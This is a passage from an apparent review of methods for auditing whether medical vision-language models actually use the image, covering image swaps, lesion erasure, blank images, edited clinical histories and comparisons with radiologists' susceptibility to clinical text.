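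Those four systems still kept between 40% and 52% of their correct answers when the film had the opposite label. The film-only classifier, which receives no text, kept 40.5%, so a system can keep a share in this range without relying on text. On a yes/no question, a system that changes its correct answer after an opposite-label swap has got the new film right. A system that reads films badly will therefore keep many of its old answers even if it relies only on the film. SSP measures how well a system reads the replacement films as well as whether it uses them.

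The rates also varied widely between findings, which the averages don't show. The four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus), but three of them changed only 2% to 6% on atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung).

### The same swap with a report present

A model that uses the X-ray when given only a question may stop using it when also given a report. Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Modalens*, tested this with MedGemma-27B on 3,199 MIMIC-CXR cases, asking 14 questions about each. They replaced each X-ray with another, usually from the same patient, and kept the question and any report unchanged. The answer changed in 20.94% of trials without the report and 4.26% with it. Three other models showed the same pattern, with differences of 13 to 20 percentage points.

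With the report present, the few answers that still changed hardly depended on whether the new film had a different label for the finding. In a version of the test with no instruction to answer yes or no, MedGemma-27B changed its answer in 4.30% of trials where the label was different and in 4.81% where it was the same. The film still had some influence, because the log-odds of "yes" moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of trials. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made no clear difference.

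Following the report here is not necessarily a mistake, because the labels again come from the reports. But the result means that an image swap should use the kind of text the model will receive in practice, because a model that passes with a bare question could behave very differently when given a full record.

### What a model can score without the film

Testing language models on the questions alone measures how much of a benchmark score is available without an image. MedGemma-27B, without the film, scored 55.3% across all 2,548 questions, higher than two VLMs that did receive the film, LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%).

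It did so mostly by answering "Yes", as it did for 92.6% of the questions about findings. On the 452 questions where the finding is always present, it scored 91.8%, but a program that always answered "Yes" would score 100%. On 1,400 questions with a more even mix of correct answers, it scored 46.4%, worse than the 53.6% from always answering "No".

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also compared the systems' balanced accuracy on the 1,976 questions that need the image. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "Yes" cases and the accuracy on "No" cases, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Gemma-4-26B, the best VLM, beat the text-only model by 10.4 points. MedGemma-1.5-4B beat it by only 4.6 points, so a system can clearly use the image and still gain little from it.

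A text-only control can show that questions are answerable without the image, but it does not show how another model reached its answers, because two models can have the same score and get different questions right.

### Covering the finding

Swapping the film changes the patient, the medical devices and often the view, so a changed answer may not be due to the finding. For a narrower test, Lotfinia and colleagues used 452 films on which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. They blacked out the box, then blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere as a control. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed.

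| System | Finding covered | Far corner covered | Matched position covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Film-only classifier | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

The matched position was usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest. It is a better control than a corner, which contains little anatomy. Using it instead of a corner reduces the effect attributable to the finding from 27.9 points to 18.2 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. All four systems still changed more answers when the finding was covered than when the matched position was.

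The film-only classifier has the lowest rate in the first column even though the film is its only input, so a low rate does not mean that a system ignores the film. The classifier probably finds evidence outside the box. Two radiologists checked 120 of the boxes. One thought that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other thought that only 47 did.

Radiologists can also answer correctly with the box covered. Two of them read 200 films, half with the finding and half without, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, compared with 50.0% to 73.0% for the eight systems. When the box was covered, one radiologist changed 38.4% of his or her correct answers and the other only 13.3%. The three VLMs that used the image fell between the two, changing 20.5% to 27.7%. On cases that a VLM and a radiologist had both answered correctly, the VLMs changed significantly more answers than the second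 radiologist, but not significantly fewer than the first. (The comparison isn't exact, because the radiologists saw larger images and knew that some had a black rectangle.)

The reader study also shows that a test set can be misleading if every finding is present. On a second set of 80 films, all with the finding present, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always saying "Yes", while three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

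### Erasing the lesion

A black rectangle looks unnatural and signals that something is missing. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) instead used an inpainting program to fill in the lesion to match the surrounding tissue. As a control, they applied the same program to an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion intact. They tested nine commercial models in November 2026 on colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds, and MRI and CT scans.

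The main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG). A model "denies" a lesion if it answers that the lesion is absent or refers the case without deciding.

$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

The gap is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and for one that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit. The table shows four of the nine models and MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram and colleagues trained on images edited this way.

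| Model | Correct on images with a lesion | Lesion reported after erasure | Lesion reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

Gemini 4 Argon did best of the nine models, but it still reported a lesion in 41.1% of the 219 images from which one had been erased. The models' accuracies were within 6 points of each other on images with a lesion but about 20 points apart on erased ones, so accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal how much the models differed.

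Some of those reports may have been correct, because about half of the questions asked only whether there was "an abnormality", and a different abnormality could have remained in the image. When the question named the finding, the nine models still reported it on 37.7% to 53.5% of erased images. The lesion-free images are also an imperfect comparison, because they don't always show the same part of the body.

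A more serious concern is that the edits may not have fully removed the lesions. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, checked 36 of the erasures, each in their own specialty. They still saw the finding in 16, so the erasures failed the criterion Gurram and colleagues had set in advance, which allowed none. On the 20 that the specialists accepted, the nine models together still reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%). Leftover traces of the lesion therefore explain only part of the result, although 20 images with one reader each are a small sample. The gastroenterologist is also an author of the study, and more radiologists are still reading the images.

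The text alone doesn't explain the result either. When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the images with a plain grey one and asked the same questions, none of the nine models reported a finding, and all nine responded with requests for a better image. The false reports appeared only with real medical images, where a model may have been responding to the surrounding tissue or an instrument, for example. Continuing to report a lesion after it has been removed from the image is therefore a different fault from relying on clinical text, and a text-edit audit would not find it.

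### Training on the edited images

MedScope-4B answered that the lesion was absent on 90.4% of the erased images but on only 14.6% of the control-edited ones, so it had not simply learned to answer "absent" when it detected an edit. This result was due to the edited images in the training data. After the first stage of training, models trained with these images had an average ESG of 0.741, compared with 0.279 for models trained without them.

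The improvement did not carry over to ordinary images. Gurram and colleagues tested the models on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from the same video, with a polyp in one frame and not the other. On the equivalent measure, MedScope-4B scored 0.243, the same as before its training, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466. On a set of images from new sources, MedScope-4B rarely reported erased lesions (8.3%), but it was right on only 47.6% of the images with a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. It missed the pneumothorax on all 48 films that had one; its first training stage had included only four pneumothorax images.

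A later version, also trained on unedited images, scored 0.612 on 116 colonoscopy pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.526, and the difference could be due to chance. But the later version also reported more of the lesions that had been erased from images in the new sources, 22.0% instead of 8.3%. Training on edited images mainly improved performance on edited images, so a better score on this kind of audit is weak evidence that a model reads real images better.

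### Missing, blank and random images

Removing the image shows what a model answers from the text alone, while replacing it with another patient's image shows whether the answer changes with the image's content. The two tests can give very different impressions of the same model, and the choice of substitute image also affects the result.

*Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on yes/no questions from three benchmarks. The table shows the average results for seven models.

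| Image | Accuracy | Confidence | "Yes" answers | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 76.2% | 87.1% | 48.7% | – |
| Missing | 54.4% | 79.0% | 49.6% | 60.4% |
| Black | 54.0% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Random medical image | 56.0% | 90.1% | 29.4% | 61.9% |

The models were most confident with the wrong image. Wu and colleagues also emphasise that about 60% of the answers stayed the same, but with only two possible answers, two unrelated sets would agree about half the time at the average "Yes" rates in the table. The correct answer for a random image may also be the same as for the original, which is why Lotfinia and colleagues matched their replacements by label.

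Black and random images also made the models answer "Yes" much less often, so these images are not neutral substitutes, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Lotfinia and colleagues saw an extreme case when they replaced the radiographs with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three VLMs that used the image either declined to answer or said "No" to every question about a finding. Their accuracy then depended only on how many of the correct answers were "No".

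The method of removing the image can change which model appears to rely on it. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version trained further on medical images and questions. Replacing the image with a blank one lowered their accuracy by almost the same amount, 13.0 and 12.5 points. Leaving the image out lowered the original model's accuracy by 22.0 points and the medically trained version's by only 4.0.

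The group also uses a visual reliance score, which is the accuracy with the real image minus the accuracy with a shuffled one. The group's earlier paper, *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Visual Grounding in Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (2026), reports this score alongside image sensitivity, the share of answers that change when the image is shuffled. On 100 radiology questions, further training raised the visual reliance score from 0.09 to 0.17 but lowered image sensitivity from 43% to 29%. The group interprets this as the model using the image less.

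There is a more favourable reading. Let $b$ be the share of questions that the model gets right only with the real image, and $h$ the share that it gets right only with the shuffled one. If every question has two possible answers, then

$$\text{visual reliance} = b - h, \qquad \text{image sensitivity} = b + h$$

Solving for both models gives $b = 0.26$ and $h = 0.17$ before the training, and $b = 0.23$ and $h = 0.06$ after it. Most of the lost sensitivity would then come from cases where the real image had led the model to a wrong answer. With only 100 questions, the change may also be partly noise.

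The meaning of "shuffled" in these results is also unclear. The earlier paper describes replacing the image with a random one from the same benchmark, while the later paper describes cutting the original into patches and rearranging them. Yet the scores for the three models in both papers match almost exactly, so they probably come from the same runs and one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The difference matters because a rearranged radiograph still shows the patient's tissue, while another patient's radiograph may show the opposite finding.

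## When a model should follow the clinical text

A patient's history is evidence, just as the image is. A text-edit audit penalizes a model for following the edited text, but a changed answer shows bad judgement only if the image was clear enough to outweigh the text. A short probability calculation shows when it is.

### How far a history should move the answer

Suppose the question is whether a patient has pneumonia. The strength of the film as evidence is its likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more often films like this one come from patients with pneumonia than from patients without it. The history sets the odds before anyone looks at the film, and the film multiplies them:

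$$\text{odds after the film} = \text{odds from the history} \times \text{LR}$$

In an invented example, one patient history implies a 10% chance of pneumonia (odds of 1/9) and another implies 40% (odds of 2/3). A chest X-ray with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises these to odds of 4/9 and 8/3, or probabilities of 31% and 73%. A careful reader who must answer yes or no should answer "no" with the first history and "yes" with the second, although the X-ray is the same.

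If the lungs look clear enough to give a likelihood ratio of 0.05, the probability is only 3% even with the more worrying history, so the model should not switch to "yes".

| Likelihood ratio of the film | History implies 10% | History implies 40% | Should a yes/no answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 3% | No |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | No |
| 4 | 31% | 73% | Yes |
| 50 | 85% | 97% | No |

With these two histories, the answer should change for any film with a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 9, assuming "yes" means "more likely than not". If it means "likely enough to start antibiotics", a doctor might answer "yes" at a probability of 20%, and the range becomes 0.375 to 2.25.

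Probabilities allow a finer test than yes/no answers. Changing the history from the 10% one to the 40% one multiplies the odds by six whatever the film looks like, as long as the film's likelihood ratio is the same with both. The model's log-odds should then rise by $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$. A much larger rise means the model gives the text too much weight, and a much smaller one means too little, even if the yes/no answer stays the same.

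In an audit the edited history is false, so a model can reason well from it and still give the wrong answer. The harmful flip rate includes these answers along with wrong answers that come from poor reasoning. The likelihood ratio also depends on the reader, because a film that would be enough for a radiologist to make the diagnosis may give a weak model almost no information.

Audits could allow for this by having several radiologists grade each film for clarity without any text, then reporting flips separately for clear and doubtful films. But nobody knows exactly what probability a real history implies, so audits also need radiologists to read the same films with the same original and edited texts. The model's shifts can then be compared with theirs. *MC-CXR* has no such comparison, and the quiz respondents in Buckley and colleagues' study saw only the original text.

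### What a true history does to radiologists

*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviews 20 studies. In most of them, the same readers interpreted the same images with different amounts of clinical information. The review concludes that the information improves accuracy, confidence and the relevance of the report. The evidence is of moderate quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9 on the review's checklist.

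The benefit of clinical information varies widely between studies. In one study from 1992, telling seven readers exactly where an injured limb hurt raised their accuracy from 72% to 80%. In another from 1990, a general history made no significant difference to how five readers interpreted 247 chest films. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three radiologists read CT scans of 84 patients, 64 with cancer. Clinical information raised their accuracy in detecting the primary tumour from 77% to 87%. The reader with one year of experience improved from 70% to 86%, and the one with 15 years from 85% to 92%.

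A clinical history can also make a reader see things that aren't there. A small 1981 study, described in Castillo and colleagues' review, used seven chest films with subtle abnormalities. Readers found 38% of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated and 84% when it pointed towards them. They also reported nine abnormalities that did not exist, all of them suggested by the history.

The most useful human figure for an audit is how often a genuine history changes a reading at all. In *Impact of Clinical History on Chest Radiograph Interpretation* (Test, Shah and colleagues, 2013), six radiologists read 100 chest films of children with suspected pneumonia, first without a history and six months later with one. They looked for an alveolar infiltrate, the sign most suggestive of bacterial pneumonia. On average, each radiologist changed their answer on 10 films (range 6 to 19). Three tended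 to report the sign more often with the history and two less often. On one film, five of the six changed their answer, four towards an infiltrate and one away from it.

Ordinary inconsistency explains some of these changes. The set included ten duplicate films, and the published kappa values imply that, without a history, the radiologists contradicted themselves on 2 of 60 duplicate pairs (3%). The history probably accounts for most of the rest, although the duplicates were read in a single round and the other comparison spans six months. Test and colleagues could not independently tell which readings were right, so their 10% is the rate of all changes, not a harmful flip rate like the 31% for reliable indications in *MC-CXR*.

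### What a false history does to radiologists

The University of Washington's *Interpreting mammograms* (1996) describes an experiment close to a text-edit audit. Ten radiologists read mammograms with and without clinical histories, then saw five of the cases again with a deliberately false history. On average, four of the ten changed an earlier diagnosis, but only one changed a recommendation on whether to do a biopsy. Scoring the diagnosis would therefore have shown four times as much influence as scoring the biopsy recommendation.

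Zhianpour and Janghorbani (2003), in *Effect of Clinical Information on Brain CT Scan Interpretation*, gave three radiologists the same 100 brain scans three times, first with no clinical information, then with true information, then with false information. The radiologists did not know that the scans were repeated or that some of the information was misleading. Compared with the first round, their diagnosis changed in 29% of readings with true information and 24% with false information. The paper reports that true information made readings more accurate and false information made them less accurate, but its accuracy counts can't be right. It gives 180 both as the number of readings that never changed and as the number correct at the start, then reports that 72 of those 180 became wrong. This mistake doesn't affect the rates of change. Someone who saw only the 24% might attribute all of those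 changes to the information being false, but true information changed diagnoses more often.

*Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Babcook, Norman and Coblentz, 1993) separates clear images from doubtful ones, which neither of the previous studies does. It used children's films already graded as definite bronchiolitis (an infection of the small airways), equivocal bronchiolitis, equivocal normal or definite normal. All the definite films and half of the equivocal ones came with a correct history, and the other equivocal films came with a false one. When the history mentioned bronchiolitis, radiologists reported significantly more signs of it on the equivocal normal films, but the history made no significant difference on the equivocal bronchiolitis films.

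Babcook and colleagues conclude that the history changes how radiologists interpret features, to the point that they report signs of disease on normal films. The calculation above doesn't justify going that far, because a history of bronchiolitis is a good reason to think the child has it but can't add a feature to the film. The experiment doesn't test whether a false history misleads radiologists when the image is clear, because no definite film came with a false history.

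*Biasing influence of mental shortcuts on diagnostic decision making* (2022) reports that earlier diagnostic information could override what radiologists would otherwise have seen on a mammogram. Without that information, the same radiologists detected cancer in the same mammograms very accurately, so the images were readable. *Cognitive bias in diagnostic radiology*, from the Radiological Society of North America, gives names to such errors. "Diagnostic momentum" is the uncritical adoption of a diagnosis from an earlier report, and "blind obedience" is unquestioning acceptance of the referring doctor's label.

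Radiologists are therefore a useful reference but not an ideal one. If a model changes its reading of a clear film when the clinical text is edited, that is a mistake, even if radiologists do so just as often.

Experts also disagree about when a radiologist should read the history. The University of Washington researchers and Zhianpour and Janghorbani recommend forming a first impression from the image alone, and the reference site Radiopaedia gives similar advice. In *The role of clinical history in the interpretation of chest radiographs*, Small (2021) finds conflicting evidence but reports that readers are more accurate when they search the film freely, without a preconceived idea. An experiment in Castillo and colleagues' review instead supports reading the history first. Nine readers interpreted 64 children's films with an AUROC of 0.675 without a history, 0.693 when they received it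 after viewing the film, and 0.745 when they received it before. Only the history given beforehand helped significantly, probably because readers then knew where to look.

### What the image shows and what the patient has

Much of the dispute over whether the image should have priority comes from confusing two questions a doctor may ask: what the film shows and what disease the patient has.

The case for prioritizing the image is strongest when someone else will combine the film with the history. Suppose pneumonia has a base rate of 10%, the history multiplies its odds by six, and the film multiplies them by four. The correct probability is then 73%. If the radiologist uses the history to reach that figure, and the referring doctor takes it as evidence from the film alone, the doctor will count the history a second time, raising the odds from 8/3 to 16 and the probability to 94%. Reading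 the film without the history avoids this and can also reveal that the history is wrong.

The case for using all the evidence is strongest when the answer is the final diagnosis. Many cases can't be diagnosed from the film alone, and radiologists are usually more accurate when they have a true history. Lee and colleagues give the current film priority in their benchmark, but they accept that using clinical context is part of the standard of care. They are concerned that the context varies in reliability. They also point out that a model that ignores all context may look stable without showing that it can use reliable information.

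The wording of the task should decide which standard applies.

| Task | What should settle the answer | If a new history changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there fluid around the left lung on this film? | The film | It is an error, unless the history drew attention to something really there |
| What disease does this patient most likely have? | The film and the history | It may be right if the film leaves room for doubt |
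| Does the film support the referring doctor's diagnosis? | The film, compared with the text | It may be right even on a clear film, because a different diagnosis makes it a different question |

Many audits use wording that falls between these. The options in *MC-CXR* include pleural effusion, which a film can show directly, and pneumonia, which is a disease. Test and colleagues argue that only an invasive test such as a lung biopsy can truly establish whether a reading of pneumonia is accurate. A model told to act as a radiologist and pick one option could reasonably use the indication to choose between pneumonia and another cause of the same shadow.

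Lee and colleagues nearly halved GPT-5.5's flips under misleading draft notes by giving it a conflict-aware instruction, so some of the original flips may reflect an unclear task. The remaining flips are harder to explain that way, because the instruction specified which evidence should take priority.

A system can also read the image alone, then read it again with the text, and show the doctor both results. Unlike a radiologist who has already seen the history, a model can start a new run with no memory of it.

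### Whether the test resembles practice

Real clinical text is often wrong, but its errors usually differ from the ones that audits introduce. One study in Castillo and colleagues' review compared 315 requests for spine MRI and abdominal CT with the doctors' own notes. In 135 cases (43%), missing or inaccurate information in the request could have affected the interpretation. Audits more often insert a confident false diagnosis, such as one attributed to an "esteemed colleague". Leaving heart failure out of the history, or copying in a diagnosis that the patient no longer has, would be closer to real hospital errors.

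Another study in the review looked at naturally occurring errors in clinical requests. Radiologists reported 50 CT examinations, each read by two of them, before and after seeing the original request. They changed 19 of the 100 reports. The reports became less accurate in three of the five cases where the request contained wrong information, but five cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

An edit can also be so persuasive that following it is reasonable. If a vignette implies a 95% chance of pneumonia, the odds before the film are 19 to 1. Even a very clear film, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05, then leaves a probability of 49%. Some of the answers that flipped under Buckley and colleagues' strongly suggestive vignettes may therefore be defensible. Asking radiologists to estimate the probability from the text alone would show how strong each edit is.

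The reference answers need the same scrutiny. Apart from the risk of label leakage, a radiologist who writes a report has usually read the indication, so a label taken from that report may already depend on the history. An audit that treats this label as the answer "from the image" compares the model with a reader who had more information than the image. Having a radiologist confirm each label helps, as in *MC-CXR*, but that radiologist also worked with the reports. A biopsy is more independent, but it establishes what the patient has, which the image may not show, because two tumours can look alike on a scan and different under a microscope.

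A model may also have been trained on public test images and their answers, so it could answer correctly despite a false history because it memorized the case. Agbareia, Omar and colleagues (2024) tried to guard against this in *Visual-textual integration in LLMs for medical diagnosis* by adding 20 images published after the models' training data ended to 100 older public ones. Physicians wrote new histories for all of them. Given both image and text, GPT-4o scored 89% on the older cases and 70% on the recent ones.

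GPT-4o probably did worse on the recent cases because they were harder for it, not because it remembered the older images. With the text alone, where remembering an image couldn't help, it scored 50% on the recent cases and 75% on the older ones. Adding the images raised its score by 20 points on the recent cases and 14 points on the older ones. Three primary care physicians scored about 71% on both sets with the images. (The paper also gives them a combined score of 78.8%, which is impossible because it is higher than both.) Private images are a better safeguard against memorization than recent ones. In Chiu and colleagues' audit, the AI-edited label had a similar effect on the private X-rays and the public images.

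Forced choices can make a moderate change in a model's estimate look like a reversal. If the estimate moves from 31% to 73%, a yes/no format records only a switch from "no" to "yes". Asking for the visible findings, a ranked list of diagnoses and a probability for each would show whether the history changed the findings the model reported or only which disease it ranked as most likely.

### Errors with more than one possible cause

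Two studies from 2026 conclude that text misled the models they tested, but neither includes the comparisons that would establish it.

*Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* tested one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on 42 patients with biopsy-confirmed bone tumours and similar lesions. To imitate remote consultations, a specialist photographed the scans from a monitor with a handheld smartphone, and the photos included glare. The model also received the patient's age, sex and a short history. Researchers ran it both as a radiologist and as a bone cancer specialist, with and without passages retrieved from a textbook and a treatment guideline.

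The study attributes several errors to the patient's age. In one case, a 47-year-old woman had a harmless bone cyst with regular edges, but the model described ill-defined margins and suggested cancer that had spread to the bone. Describing margins that weren't there is a fault, but the diagnosis is harder to judge. Cancer that has spread to the bone is a common cause of bone lesions in older adults, and the researchers had deliberately excluded all patients who had it without giving the model this information. The model's guess was therefore certain to be wrong in this test, although it would often be right in a hospital.

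Other explanations are possible for most of the errors, and each would need its own comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The photographs were too poor | The same cases with the original scans |
| The model can't recognise these tumours | The original scans without any history |
| The age or history misled it | The same images with only that detail changed |
| The retrieved passages misled it | Unrelated passages of the same length |
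| The answer varies between runs | The same input several times |

The study reports none of these, but it does compare the same cases with and without retrieved passages. In the radiologist role, correct first diagnoses fell from 12 to 6, with seven cases going from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The study gives a p-value of 0.03, but an exact binomial test, the usual choice for so few pairs, gives 0.07. The model also ran at a temperature of 0.7, so its answers could vary. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of image quality, retrieved text and the model's way of combining them.

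Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on questions about low back pain. The models' recommendations were accurate 88.4% of the time in written advice. Five further cases included images. The models averaged 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 4 on the three cases that asked for a description of the scan, and 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5 on the two that added a history and test results conflicting with the scan.

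Zhang and colleagues attribute the better result to "textual masking", meaning that the models took the diagnosis from the text and ignored the image. In one case, most models correctly diagnosed ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The text included a positive test for HLA-B27, a gene variant common in people with the disease, and using that result was good medical practice. Textual masking is a plausible explanation, but the two groups of cases differ in the patients, the task and the scoring scale, and the researchers did not test the models on either of the conflicting cases with only the text or only the image.

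The study treats the lack of perfect scores as mathematical evidence that the models missed findings on the scans. Its scoring rules don't support this, because a response with every diagnosis right scored only 4 if up to a quarter of its treatment advice broke the guidelines. The study could have run each of the two cases with the image alone, the text alone, and the image with a history that agreed with it. Those runs would have shown whether the models could see the findings and whether the conflicting text made them overlook any.
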